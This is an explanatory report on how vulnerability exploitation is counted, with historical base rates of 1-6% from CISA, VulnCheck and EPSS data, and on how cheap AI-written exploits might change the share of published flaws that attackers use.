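# How AI-written exploits could change the share of software vulnerabilities that attackers use

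## What is an exploited vulnerability, and who keeps count?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone could use to break its security, for instance to read private data or take control of the computer running it. Software makers and researchers publish tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a year, and by most counts attackers use between one and a few percent of them. Writing a working attack has usually taken an expert's time, but AI models can now do much of that work cheaply. The question is whether attackers will exploit a larger share of published vulnerabilities as a result, and how much larger.

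Measuring a change in the share of vulnerabilities that attackers use requires a count of the ones they exploit. Several organisations keep one, but they disagree on what to include, and none of them sees every attack.

### The life of one flaw

Ghost is a program for running blogs and news sites. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, found a flaw in it that let anyone pull information from a site's database without logging in. Anthropic's record of the find, *ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR · TryGhost/Ghost* (2026), lists 18 February 2026 as the date Ghost's developers released a fixed version.

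Two days later the flaw had a public entry under the number CVE-2026-26980. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a list that gives each publicly known vulnerability its own identifier. People in the field call a listed vulnerability "a CVE". The CVE programme authorises software makers, open-source projects, research groups and others to issue the numbers. According to *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a guide from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, an entry counts as published once it has a number, a description and at least one public reference.

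A fix protects only the sites that install it. The time between a fix becoming visible and reaching users is called the patch gap, and it is risky because anyone can study the fix and the CVE entry to learn where the flaw was. An exploit is code, or a procedure, that makes use of a vulnerability. Researchers often publish a simple one, called a "proof of concept", to show that the flaw is real. The first public exploit code for the Ghost vulnerability appeared on 30 March, 38 days after the CVE entry, according to the timeline in ThreatCluster's *Critical SQL Injection Vulnerability in Ghost CMS Exploited*.

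Attackers then used the flaw to plant malicious code on more than 700 web domains, according to the Chinese security firm Qianxin, whose finding Thailand's computer emergency team passed on in ThaiCERT's *Critical SQL Injection Vulnerability in Ghost CMS Exploited to Inject Malicious Scripts* (26 May 2026). Harvard and Oxford were among the victims, according to CybelAngel's *CVE-2026-26980*. The fix had been out for three months, but hundreds of site owners had not installed it. The Ghost flaw was now "exploited in the wild", meaning that someone had used it in a real attack on systems without their owners' consent.

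These steps do not always come in this order. Ghost's flaw is an n-day, meaning that attacks began after it was disclosed and fixed. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before it is disclosed or before a fix exists. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's yearly review of zero-days (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), describes criminals who broke into companies through Oracle's business software, E-Business Suite, by 9 August 2025 at the latest, weeks before Oracle had a patch.

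Many statistics blur the line between zero-days and n-days because they measure from the day of the CVE entry. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 2026*, found that about 29% of the vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in 2025 were attacked on or before the day of their CVE entry, and warned that not all of the same-day cases were zero-days. The fix for Ghost, for example, came out two days before its CVE entry, so an attack on the day of the entry would have been an n-day that looked like a zero-day in the data.

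### Exploitable is not exploited

News reports often don't distinguish between flaws that attackers could exploit, flaws with public exploit code, and flaws that attackers have used. The last group is much smaller than the first.

Exploitability is a judgement about ease. CISA lists what goes into it: whether exploit code is available, whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack needs special access, how much skill it takes, and whether it could spread by itself from machine to machine. None of this is evidence of an attack. Nor is a high score on CVSS, the standard severity scale from 0 to 10, which as Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, points out rates how bad exploitation would be in theory. (A separate system, EPSS, estimates the probability that it will happen within 30 days.)

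Public exploit code is easier to count than attacks, but it isn't a reliable sign of them. VulnCheck (2026), a company that collects and sells data on vulnerabilities, tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 CVEs with 2025 identifiers. Much of the growth in exploits came from AI-generated code, some of which did not work. In 2025 VulnCheck also found evidence for the first time that 884 vulnerabilities, old and new, had been attacked. Attackers don't always need public code. For example, roughly a third of the 2025 CVEs that ransomware gangs used still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. When an AI model writes a working exploit in a test, it adds to the number of exploits, but whether it adds to the number of exploited vulnerabilities depends on what attackers do.

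CISA counts a flaw as exploited when there is reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without its owner's permission. Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines, doing security research and publishing a proof of concept do not count. CISA does include attempted exploitation, where the code reaches a decoy or a machine that is not vulnerable. Its definition therefore covers flaws that attackers have tried to use without success, which many readers would not expect from the word "exploited". The European Union's definition in the Cyber Resilience Act, quoted in *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026), also requires reliable evidence and the lack of the owner's permission.

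### How exploitation comes to light

Evidence of attacks comes from several kinds of observer, and most of them reported on a flaw nicknamed React2Shell at about the same time. The flaw, in a widely used toolkit for building websites, became public on 3 December 2025.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw attempts to exploit the flaw on its network within hours, according to its *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*. Amazon, using honeypots (decoy machines that attract and record attacks), reported that two Chinese state-linked groups were already trying to exploit it, according to Techzine's *React2Shell exploited hours after discovery*. Japan's coordination centre for computer incidents, JPCERT/CC, received several reports from victims. Its *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026) reconstructs a case in which more than one attacker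 got into the same victim's systems within a short time and someone defaced the website.

Different ways of detecting exploitation provide different evidence. Network monitoring and honeypots (decoy systems) catch many attempts early, but an attempt on a decoy harms nobody. Incident response, the investigation of a break-in, can establish that an attack succeeded, though usually later and only where the victim noticed and called for help.

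Software makers are another source. Garrity notes that Microsoft, Apple and Google's Android team often disclose known attacks in the same notice that announces the fix. In the European Union, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products since 11 September 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a vulnerability and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance.

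Most of the evidence in the catalogues is second-hand. GCVE's *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs*, a site that compares several public lists of exploited vulnerabilities (but not VulnCheck's), covered 3,135 vulnerabilities on 27 September 2026. For 58% of them, the only evidence was reports passed on by others. Another 32% had both reports and first-hand observation, and 10% had observation alone. Lists that agree are not always independent. When a vulnerability is on more than one list, the lists give the same date about half the time, often because one is copied from another.

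### Two catalogues, two rules

The two most important lists here are CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue and VulnCheck's list of the same name. The figures in the last two rows are from Garrity.

| | CISA | VulnCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Reliable evidence of an attack or attempted attack | Any public report of exploitation, or a detection by VulnCheck's own sensors |
| CVE number | Must exist already | If there is none, VulnCheck asks for one or issues it |
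| Fix | There must be a clear action to take, such as an update | Not needed |
| Scope | Relevance to US federal interests | No limit |
| Entries added in 2025 | 245 | 884 |
| Vendors affected | 99 | 518 |

CISA's rules reflect the catalogue's purpose, which is to tell federal agencies what to fix. A directive of 10 June 2026 from CISA (2026) made a vulnerability's presence in the catalogue one of the factors that decide how fast agencies must deal with it, and an agency can hardly meet a deadline for a flaw that has no remedy. Taking a product off the network counts as a remedy if its maker no longer supports it. The security company runZero reports the condition about federal interests, and adds that CISA interprets it broadly to include critical infrastructure and some systems of allied governments. Even so, Cisco Talos calls the catalogue conservative and limited by what the US government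 can see.

VulnCheck's list is broader. Its *Coverage Criteria* set essentially one condition, which is either a public report of exploitation or a detection by the company's "canaries", real vulnerable machines that it puts online to see who attacks them. The list is therefore only as good as the reports it draws on. *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) Thoughts* (2024), a post on jericho.blog, argues that "known" is a matter of degree, with CISA near the strict end.

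Weak evidence on VulnCheck's side doesn't explain the whole difference, though. In the first half of 2026, its canaries recorded attacks on 61 newly exploited vulnerabilities. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that only 12 of those were in CISA's catalogue. VulnCheck had observed attacks on the other 49 directly. Anyone who uses CISA's list to measure exploitation in general, rather than exploitation that concerns the US government, will therefore undercount it.

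### Why every count is a minimum

Some attacks go undetected. Attackers favour routers, firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network, and most of these cannot run the monitoring software that companies put on ordinary computers. Charrier and colleagues counted 14 zero-days in such devices in 2025 and think the true number is probably higher. They also suspect that part of the recent fall in browser zero-days is due to attackers getting better at hiding. Google's team began to track the Oracle campaign about seven weeks after it started. The criminals had given it away by emailing executives to boast of the data they had stolen, which spies using the same exploit would not have done.

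Evidence of exploitation also arrives late. According to GCVE, CISA added half of the entries in its catalogue more than 246 days after the CVE was published, and a quarter more than three and a half years after. Those figures overstate the normal delay, because CISA started the catalogue in November 2021 and added many older flaws. But the delay is real, so the record is least complete for the most recent vulnerabilities, which are the ones that would show an effect of AI.

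The third difficulty is that a catalogue grows when its sources grow, which looks like a rise in attacks to someone who sees only the totals. VulnCheck (2025) explained a jump in its own list that year. It had started to use reports from CrowdSec, a network that shares data on attacks, and gained more than 70 entries. It had also searched the records of Shadowserver, a foundation that runs honeypots around the world, and found attacks on flaws that had never received a CVE number. It issued more than 30 numbers itself, many for old weaknesses in cameras and network equipment.

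The same doubt applies to CISA's list. *CISA KEV 2026* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that the agency added 324 entries between 1 January and 27 November 2026, compared with 224 in the same period of 2025. But in May, CISA (2026) opened a web form through which anyone can nominate a vulnerability, and the European reporting duty began in September. The total alone does not show how much of the increase comes from attackers and how much from better reporting.

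Nobody can say how large the hidden part is, but VulnCheck's canaries provide one rough clue. By the time VulnCheck launched them, they had recorded attacks on 231 vulnerabilities in its list, and for 20 of these, about one in eleven, there had been no earlier public evidence of attacks. Sensors of this kind mostly catch attackers who sweep the internet for any machine they can get into, and would miss an intruder who goes after a single company.

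### Why the number of published vulnerabilities matters too

The exploited share is the number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited divided by the number published. AI could raise the first number by making exploits easier to write, and AI tools that find flaws, as Claude did in Ghost, raise the second.

Garrity reports that VulnCheck added 10% more exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the six months before, while the number of published CVEs grew by 45%. Attackers therefore used more flaws but a smaller share of those published. A security team needs the number to know how many exploited flaws it has to deal with, and the share to judge how likely the next flaw on its list is to matter.

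The bottom of the fraction depends on record-keeping as much as the top does. Exploited CVEs in add-ons for the website software WordPress rose quickly from 2024, after three security firms had begun issuing CVE numbers for such add-ons on a large scale. Of the 884 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck recorded as newly exploited in 2025, 81 had a CVE number only because VulnCheck had published one, in some cases with partners. Without that work, those 81 would have been missing from both parts of the fraction even though attackers were using them.

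## What share of vulnerabilities has been exploited in the past?

Estimates of the share of vulnerabilities that have been exploited range from about 1% to more than 6%, although most use the same CVE list over overlapping years. Much of the gap comes from differences in what researchers accept as evidence of an attack and how long they wait for one.

### Sensors record more attacks than reports do

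One early estimate was 1.4%. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improving vulnerability remediation through better exploit prediction* that it relied on attack signatures (patterns that security software uses to recognise known attacks) from the antivirus maker Symantec, and covered only flaws in Microsoft products. *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 1* (2018), by the research firm Cyentia Institute with the security company Kenna, put the share at 2% of 94,597 CVEs.

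Jacobs and colleagues had much wider data, including records from more than 100,000 corporate networks. They found attacks or attempted attacks on 4,183 of about 76,000 CVEs published from 2009 to 2018, or 5.5%. Many of these CVEs were also in the 2018 study, so the rise from 2% is probably due more to better data than to more attacks.

The prediction system EPSS is trained on similar sensor data. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) describes 6.4 million observations of exploitation between July 2016 and December 2022, from four organisations that monitor networks or run decoys. These observations covered 12,243 of the 192,035 CVEs published by then, or 6.4%. By May 2024 the count had reached 13,807 of 237,687 CVEs, or 5.8%, according to Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024).

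These sensors count exploitation attempts, whether or not they succeed. Many exploited CVEs are detected very rarely, and half of those in the Cyentia data were seen at no more than one in 4,600 of the monitored organisations.

Catalogues built from reports are much shorter. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense* (Mosk, 2026) combined CISA's catalogue with VulnCheck's and got 5,718 exploited CVEs, less than half the number the EPSS sensors had recorded more than two years earlier. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* counts more than 318,000 published CVEs in June 2026, so the two catalogues together cover less than 2% of the total.

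The sensors miss attacks too. They had detected exploitation of only 705 of the 1,117 vulnerabilities that CISA listed at the time of the Cyentia study. The other 412 probably include flaws that attackers used against a few chosen targets and flaws in products the sensors don't cover.

### Longer waits give higher shares

Even with the same sensors, the share of vulnerabilities found to be exploited depends on how much time attackers have had. Among the exploited CVEs in the Cyentia data, 8% had been attacked before publication, 40% by a month after publication, and 70% by a year after.

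A cohort share is the fraction of CVEs published in one period that attackers later exploited. Shares from different periods are comparable only if researchers track every CVE for the same number of days, called a fixed window. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), the paper that introduced the system, used a twelve-month window. Of the 25,159 CVEs published between June 2016 and June 2018, attackers exploited 921 (3.7%) within that window.

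The 3.7% exploited within twelve months looks much lower than the 5.5% that Jacobs and colleagues found, but most of the difference comes from the shorter period covered. If 70% of exploited CVEs are first attacked within a year, the 3.7% would eventually rise to about 5.2%.

The 2.6% figure often attributed to Kenna covers CVEs published in 2019. According to Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6*, 473 of more than 18,000 had evidence of exploitation by the middle of 2020. The CVEs had been public for six to eighteen months by then, or about a year on average, so the figure is roughly comparable with the 3.7%. The number of exploited CVEs was almost the same, at about 460 a year in the earlier cohort and 473 for 2019, but the number published had risen from about 12,600 a year to more than 18,000. The studies used different mixes of sources, so the close match in exploited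 CVEs may be partly luck.

In *Vulnerability Abundance*, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) explain the differing estimates of 2.6% and 6% by arguing that the share falls over time, because the number of exploited vulnerabilities is fairly static while the number of CVEs grows. They expect the share to keep falling. This fits the drop from 3.7% to 2.6%, but it can't explain the gap between 2.6% and 6%, because the 6% estimate is the later one. The Cyentia data also shows the share staying near 6% from 2017 to 2024, while the number of new CVEs grew by an average of 16% a year. The better explanation is that 2.6% describes a single year's CVEs about a year after publication, while 6% describes CVEs of every age, some of which attackers have had decades to use.

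Another estimate, 1 in 40, comes from how Empirical Security, the company behind EPSS, tests the model. A random guess would score about 0.025. On the usual metric, that score equals the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit, here within the 30 days that EPSS tries to predict. So in a given month, attackers at least attempt to exploit roughly 2.5% of all CVEs, or about 8,000. This is plausible, since half of the nearly 14,000 exploited CVEs in the Cyentia study had seen activity within the previous week.

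Most of that traffic targets old flaws. About 6% of the daily observations in the Cyentia data concerned CVEs less than a year old, and 38% concerned CVEs more than ten years old. The 1-in-40 figure is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to a vulnerability published today.

### Four answers for 2025

Measures of the share of vulnerabilities exploited can differ widely even when the underlying facts are the same, as they do for 2025. The *2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, Baines and Black, 2026) counts 48,174 CVEs published that year, of which 40,085 had identifiers beginning with CVE-2025.

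| Measure | Exploited CVEs | Published CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period ratio, VulnCheck's list | 884 | 48,174 | 1.8% |
| Period ratio, CISA's catalogue | 245 | 48,174 | 0.5% |
| Cohort share at the end of 2025, VulnCheck's list | 422 | 40,085 | 1.05% |
| Zero-days only, Google's count | 90 | 48,174 | 0.2% |

A period ratio divides the CVEs newly recorded as exploited in a period, whatever their age, by the CVEs published in that period. The two counts cover largely different vulnerabilities. The age figures in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) show that 320 of the 884 exploited CVEs had been public for more than a year when the first evidence of exploitation appeared, and 111 of those for more than four years.

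So the 1.8% is not the probability that attackers will exploit a CVE published in 2025. The ratio can also fall while exploitation rises. Infosecurity Magazine's *768 CVEs Exploited in the Wild in 2024* reports that VulnCheck recorded 639 newly exploited CVEs in 2023 and 768 in 2024. The count rose again to 884 in 2025. Yet the period ratio fell after peaking at 2.7% in the second half of 2023, as Garrity reports, because the number of published CVEs grew faster. The ratio is still useful because it is available as soon as the period ends and shows how much new exploitation defenders face relative to the number of newly published CVEs.

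The cohort share is closer to a probability. Condon and colleagues found that attackers had used 422 of the CVEs with 2025 identifiers by 31 December 2025. That is 1.05%, the source of the widely repeated "1%". However, the year in a CVE's identifier doesn't always match the year it was published. A Fortinet flaw and a SimpleHelp flaw, both among the ten most heavily targeted of the year, have 2024 identifiers even though the vendors disclosed them in 2025, so the 422 excludes them. Dividing 422 by all 48,174 CVEs would give 0.9%, but would count such cases in the denominator and not the numerator.

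Google's figure covers only zero-days, and Charrier and colleagues counted 90 of them among the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025. One would expect a very low share from a count that leaves out every attack on an already patched flaw, including the attacks on Ghost.

### Why recent vulnerabilities look safer than they are

Apart from corrections, the 1.05% can only go up, because attackers will still exploit some of the 2025 vulnerabilities that were unused on 31 December 2025, and evidence of earlier attacks will still come out. By that date, a CVE from January had been public for almost a year, but one from Christmas week had been public for only a few days.

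The exploited share of recent vulnerabilities could go up for a long time. Of the CVEs that VulnCheck recorded as newly exploited in 2024, half had been public for more than 192 days and a quarter for more than 1,004 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In the Cyentia study's chart, the share seems to dip in the most recent years, which the study attributes to the time attackers need to develop exploits and defenders need to notice them.

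VulnCheck's *2024 exploitation trends* reported at the end of 2024 that about 1% of that year's CVEs had been exploited. Mosk later used VulnCheck's and CISA's lists to track all 103,229 CVEs published from January 2024 to March 2026, and found that 1,624 of them, or 1.6%, had evidence of exploitation by 28 October 2026.

Comparing this with an older, more complete cohort would wrongly suggest that software had become safer. Mosk avoids the problem by counting only evidence that appears within 30, 60 or 90 days of publication, and by leaving out any CVE that has not yet been public for that long. Over the same 27 months, just over 1% of CVEs had evidence of exploitation within 90 days, about two thirds of the total share with such evidence by October 2026.

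A fixed window leaves out any exploitation that happens after it closes. Changes in detection can also make it misleading. Better sensors would detect some attacks in the second month instead of the fifth, which would raise the 90-day share even if attacks did not increase. Two groups of products can also have different shares simply because attacks on one are noticed sooner.

### Who makes the flaws that attackers use

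Mosk's breakdown by group of firms shows this. The first column covers the 13 large US firms, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and Cisco, that Anthropic chose in 2026 for early access to a model that finds software flaws. Some of them had the model only in the last weeks of the period, so the figures mostly describe the time before the model was available to them.

| CVEs published January 2024 to March 2026 | 13 large US firms | 26 other large non-Chinese firms | Chinese firms | All other firms |
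|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 9,246 | 5,287 | 3,906 | 84,790 |
| Exploited by 28 October 2026 | 2.39% | 1.42% | 1.61% | 1.49% |
| Exploited within 90 days | 1.83% | 1.10% | 0.61% | 0.98% |
| Public exploit code by 28 October 2026 | 4.61% | 2.53% | 2.25% | 4.75% |
| Number exploited | 221 | 75 | 63 | 1,265 |
| Of these, already exploited when published | 57% | 44% | 25% | 41% |
| Of these, listed by CISA | 72% | 52% | 6% | 16% |
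| Median days from publication to first evidence | 0 | 6 | 175 | 17 |

Ninety days after publication, a flaw in the big US firms' products looks three times as likely to attract attackers as a flaw in a Chinese product. By October 2026 the ratio has shrunk to about one and a half. The exploited Chinese flaws are mostly in routers and cameras from makers such as TOTOLINK and Tenda, which criminals infect in large numbers to build networks. Evidence of those attacks typically appears about six months after publication. For the US firms, the median is the day of publication, often because someone had already caught attackers using the flaw. Mosk concludes that observers see attacks on Chinese products later, not less often.

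Most exploited vulnerabilities aren't in famous products. The thousands of vendors in the last column, from Samsung and Siemens to people who write website add-ons, account for 1,265 of the 1,624. CISA lists only 16% of those 1,265.

The share of CVEs with public exploit code varies even more between sources. Across the four groups, about 4.5% of the CVEs had public exploit code in the four collections that Mosk searched. Condon and colleagues searched much more widely and found proof-of-concept code or exploit details for 26% of the CVEs with 2025 identifiers. Published code is also an incomplete guide to attacks, because only about half of the exploited CVEs in the 2009 to 2018 data had a published exploit.

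### When the rate moves and attackers don't

Changes in who reports vulnerabilities can shift the exploited share as much as a real change in attacks. The clearest recent case is the wave of CVE numbers for WordPress add-ons from 2024, which increased the number of published CVEs and probably of exploited ones too. In Mosk's data, about a third of the CVEs outside the 13 US firms came from three issuers that specialise in WordPress add-ons and small web applications.

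Changes in which flaws get CVE numbers can alter both the count and the share of exploited CVEs, even if attackers do nothing new. In a hypothetical year, attackers use 600 of 30,000 new CVEs, or 2%. The next year is the same, except that a security firm also assigns CVE numbers to 10,000 flaws in add-ons, a kind that nobody had numbered before, and attackers are using 100 of them. There are now 700 exploited CVEs among 40,000, so the count has risen by a sixth while the share has fallen to 1.75%.

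Without the 81 CVE entries that VulnCheck published, the period ratio for 2025 would have been 1.7% instead of 1.8%. Those 81 entries also equal about 70% of the rise of 116 in newly exploited CVEs between 2024 and 2025, though this comparison is rough because VulnCheck may also have published some such entries in 2024. Garrity also lists CrowdSec, which VulnCheck added as a source in 2025, among the sources whose first reports of exploitation increased most. Better reporting could therefore account for much of the 15% increase.

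The sensor data has the same weakness. Cisco and F5, two makers of network equipment, contributed to the 2024 Cyentia study but were not among the sources in the 2023 EPSS paper. New partners detect attacks that earlier ones missed, so the measured share could stay near 6% even if a constant set of sensors would have recorded a fall.

### Where a forecaster should start

The best baseline for judging whether AI changes the exploited share is the percentage of CVEs with public evidence of exploitation within 90 days of publication. In the two catalogues, this was just over 1%, or about 40 vulnerabilities a month, between January 2024 and March 2026. This measure gives every CVE the same 90 days, and the result is nearly final after that, apart from evidence that surfaces late. A rise could also come from VulnCheck adding a large new source, so a forecaster should check for that before attributing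 the rise to a change in attacks.

The chance that attackers will ever exploit a CVE is higher than the 1.6% in Mosk's data, which covers vulnerabilities that had been public for between seven and 34 months. If a quarter of exploited CVEs take longer than 1,004 days to reach the catalogue, as in VulnCheck's 2024 records, the final share would be a little over 2%. The 1.8% from 2025 is the right figure for a security team that wants to know how many newly exploited flaws of any age to expect relative to new CVEs.

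Forecasts of what EPSS's sensors will detect need a different base rate, which is about 3.7% within a year of publication and about 6% over all time. Comparing a new catalogue figure of 1% with an old sensor figure of 6% would suggest that attackers were exploiting a much smaller share of vulnerabilities than before, when only the counting method had changed.

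## Why do attackers leave most known vulnerabilities alone?

A vulnerability adds to the exploited share only if it meets five conditions. The flaw must give an attacker something useful, someone must have an exploit that works reliably, and enough systems within the attacker's reach must run the affected software. The attack must also pay better than other uses of the attacker's time, and somebody must notice it. AI that writes exploits cheaply directly changes only the availability of exploits, so its effect on the share depends on how many flaws lack a reliable exploit but meet the other four conditions.

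### From published flaw to recorded attack

Many published flaws are of little use to criminals. Some only let an attacker crash a program, and others work only for someone who already has an account on the machine. Allodi, Massacci and Williams noted in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (2021) that criminals who attack many computers at once mostly pick flaws they can exploit remotely, without an account or any action by the victim.

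Even when a flaw is usable, attackers still need a reliable exploit for it. An input that crashes a program is not yet an exploit, and an exploit that works on a test machine may fail against a well-defended target. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) stress this gap in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos cite a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which developing a working exploit took a median of 22 days.

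Few flaws get public exploit code. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) studied 75,807 vulnerabilities over six years and found public exploits for 3,164 of them. About 4.1% of CVEs had public code within 365 days. Where code appeared, the median delay was two days but the mean was 91, because a minority came out much later.

The number of victims an attacker can reach depends on how widely people use the software. An attacker who wants many victims gains very little from a flaw in a program with 50 users, or in a program that people run only on computers with no internet connection.

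Finally, someone has to identify which vulnerability an attack used. Attackers rarely announce which CVE they are using, according to F5's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV)*. Observers have to infer it from the traces the attack leaves, and for obscure software there may be no sensor to record them.

To get the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit, multiply together the fractions that pass each condition, measuring each fraction among the flaws that passed the earlier ones. People mostly write exploits for flaws that look worth attacking, so many of the flaws without exploit code would fail another condition anyway. If only 4.1% of CVEs have public exploit code, writing code for all of them would make 24 times as many flaws have code, but the exploited share would grow by less than that.

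### Attackers choose what pays

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed that criminals weigh the expected return from a crime against what the same time and money would earn elsewhere. Herley (2016) applies similar reasoning to online crime in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. An attack's average gain must exceed its average cost, which includes failed attempts, finding victims and turning access into money. Some attacks that look easy fail this test. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than it brought in.

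Herley's calculation shows how hard it is to find victims worth attacking. Suppose one potential victim in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among the rest. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

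Access to a home computer is also worth little. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, and Herley reports that criminals sold access to infected home computers in rich countries for about $100 to $180 per thousand. Companies are much more lucrative targets. Average ransom payments had passed $2 million by 2025, according to *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), and gangs preferred prominent victims to large numbers of small ones.

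Attackers can also get in without exploiting a vulnerability. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), a yearly study of data breaches, found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. Only 13% began with stolen or misused credentials, such as passwords, but credentials played a part at some stage in 39%. The routes vary with the target. In the cloud break-ins that the security firm Mandiant investigated, exploits accounted for only 6%, against 23% for voice phishing (tricking someone over the phone) and 16% for stolen credentials, according to SecurityWeek.

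An attacker who already has a working password does not need an exploit, however little it costs. Breaches through exploits can also rise without attackers using more vulnerabilities, since one flaw in a popular product can let them into hundreds of companies.

Spies choose vulnerabilities differently from criminals because they start with a particular victim. A flaw in a program that only one ministry uses may be worth weeks of work to them. Espionage groups made up 16% of the clusters of attackers that Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8% a year earlier, while financially motivated groups made up 41%, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026). The number of exposed systems hardly matters to spies, so exploits that take less work to write could widen their choice of flaws more than they widen criminals' choice. Observers are also most likely to miss attacks by spies.

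### Old exploits keep working

Even a profitable new exploit has to compete with the ones that attackers already have. Allodi, Massacci and Williams built a model of this choice, which they call the work-averse attacker. Writing an exploit costs a lot at the start and little afterwards, and its value declines as owners patch their machines. The attacker therefore keeps using the old exploit until a new one is worth the effort. In the model, the best time to introduce the new exploit is

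T* = (1/δ) · ln[ C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) · ΔN ]

where C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue from one compromised machine, and ΔN is the number of additional machines that the new exploit opens up. λ is the rate at which owners patch, and δ is the discount rate, which measures how much less the attacker values money that comes later.

A higher cost lengthens the wait, and more new machines shorten it. A second flaw in the same version of a program opens no new machines, because the old exploit already works on all of them. The ΔN term is then zero, so the wait is at its longest. Each halving of the cost then shortens the wait by a fixed amount, (ln 2)/δ, rather than by half.

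The data came from the security company Symantec, whose records cover attacks on more than a million computers for up to three years each. The researchers collected the data in 2013 and analysed 2.3 million observations, each pairing one attack with a later one on a similar system.

Most repeat attacks used the same vulnerability as before. A different vulnerability became the more likely choice only after about 800 days, and even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. An earlier version of the study, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), found that an exploit lasted about two years before attackers replaced it. How quickly they replaced it depended on how often the software changed, not on how long the vulnerability had been known.

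One pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7 was an exception to this pattern, because attackers used both although they were in the same version of the browser. The published exploit for one was essentially a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other, so the second took almost no work to write. This is a single case, but it is the closest in the study to what AI might do, and it suggests that attackers will use a redundant flaw when the exploit takes almost no work. In the model, too, attackers may add an exploit at any time when its cost falls to zero, even if it gains them little.

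The regression results are consistent with this. When attackers moved to a flaw that was easy to exploit, they attacked about 37% fewer machines than when they moved to a harder one, other things being equal. The researchers had predicted this, because a cheaper exploit pays for itself with fewer victims. But they had to use a severity rating as a proxy for cost, and the regression explained only about 13% of the variation in the number of machines attacked.

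Another possible reason for the slow turnover is that only a few people can write good exploits, and they are busy. Allodi and colleagues doubt this because many sellers compete in underground markets. Cheap AI would help attackers whether they lack the skill to write exploits or are unwilling to spend the effort.

More recent data still show attackers relying on old flaws. Verizon examined 991 vulnerabilities from CISA's catalogue with attack activity in the previous 12 months. Nearly half were attacked almost every day, and 80% of those dated from before 2024. Old exploits still work because many owners never patch the flaws. In 2025, about 9% of detected cases of CISA-listed flaws, or 47 million, looked likely to stay unfixed indefinitely.

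### What cheap exploits change

| Condition | Effect of cheap exploit writing | What stays difficult |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw is useful | Little | Flaws that only crash a program or need prior access |
| A reliable exploit exists | Removes much of the cost | Making it work on real, defended systems |
| Enough systems are exposed | Lowers the number needed to cover the cost | Software that few people run or that attackers can't reach |
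| The attack pays better than the alternatives | Makes exploits cheaper relative to phishing and passwords | Finding victims and getting money from them |
| Someone notices | None | Seeing attacks on rare software |

Attackers' use of AI fits this division so far. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They found that 69% used AI to develop tools, mostly malware, but only 6.5% used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. This may be changing. In the second half of the period, more accounts used AI for work inside networks, and the share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%, although better detection may explain part of the rise.

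If AI also takes over the work that follows a break-in, more attacks will be profitable, and the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit could change more than it would from cheap exploits alone.

### What happened when attacks got cheaper before

Exploiting vulnerabilities has become easier several times. Metasploit, for example, is a free toolkit of ready-made exploits that someone with modest skill can run. Its effect on the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit is hard to isolate, because its developers tend to write exploits for popular, easily exploited software, which attackers would favour anyway.

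Exploit kits required even less skill. These are ready-made attack tools that criminals rent to others, typically to infect people who visit a web page. They gave many more people the means to attack, but those people attacked the same few vulnerabilities. Allodi and colleagues cite research that found only a handful of exploits in such tools, and put the number of vulnerabilities that web attackers used in earnest at about 100 out of 50,000. Allodi (2018) reports in *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* that for most types of software, the top 10% of vulnerabilities accounted for 90% of attacks.

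Metasploit and exploit kits let many people use exploits that experts had already written. They made attacks easier to launch, but writing a new exploit remained about as hard as before. AI makes exploits easier to write, so it may not just lead to more attacks on the same flaws, as those tools did.

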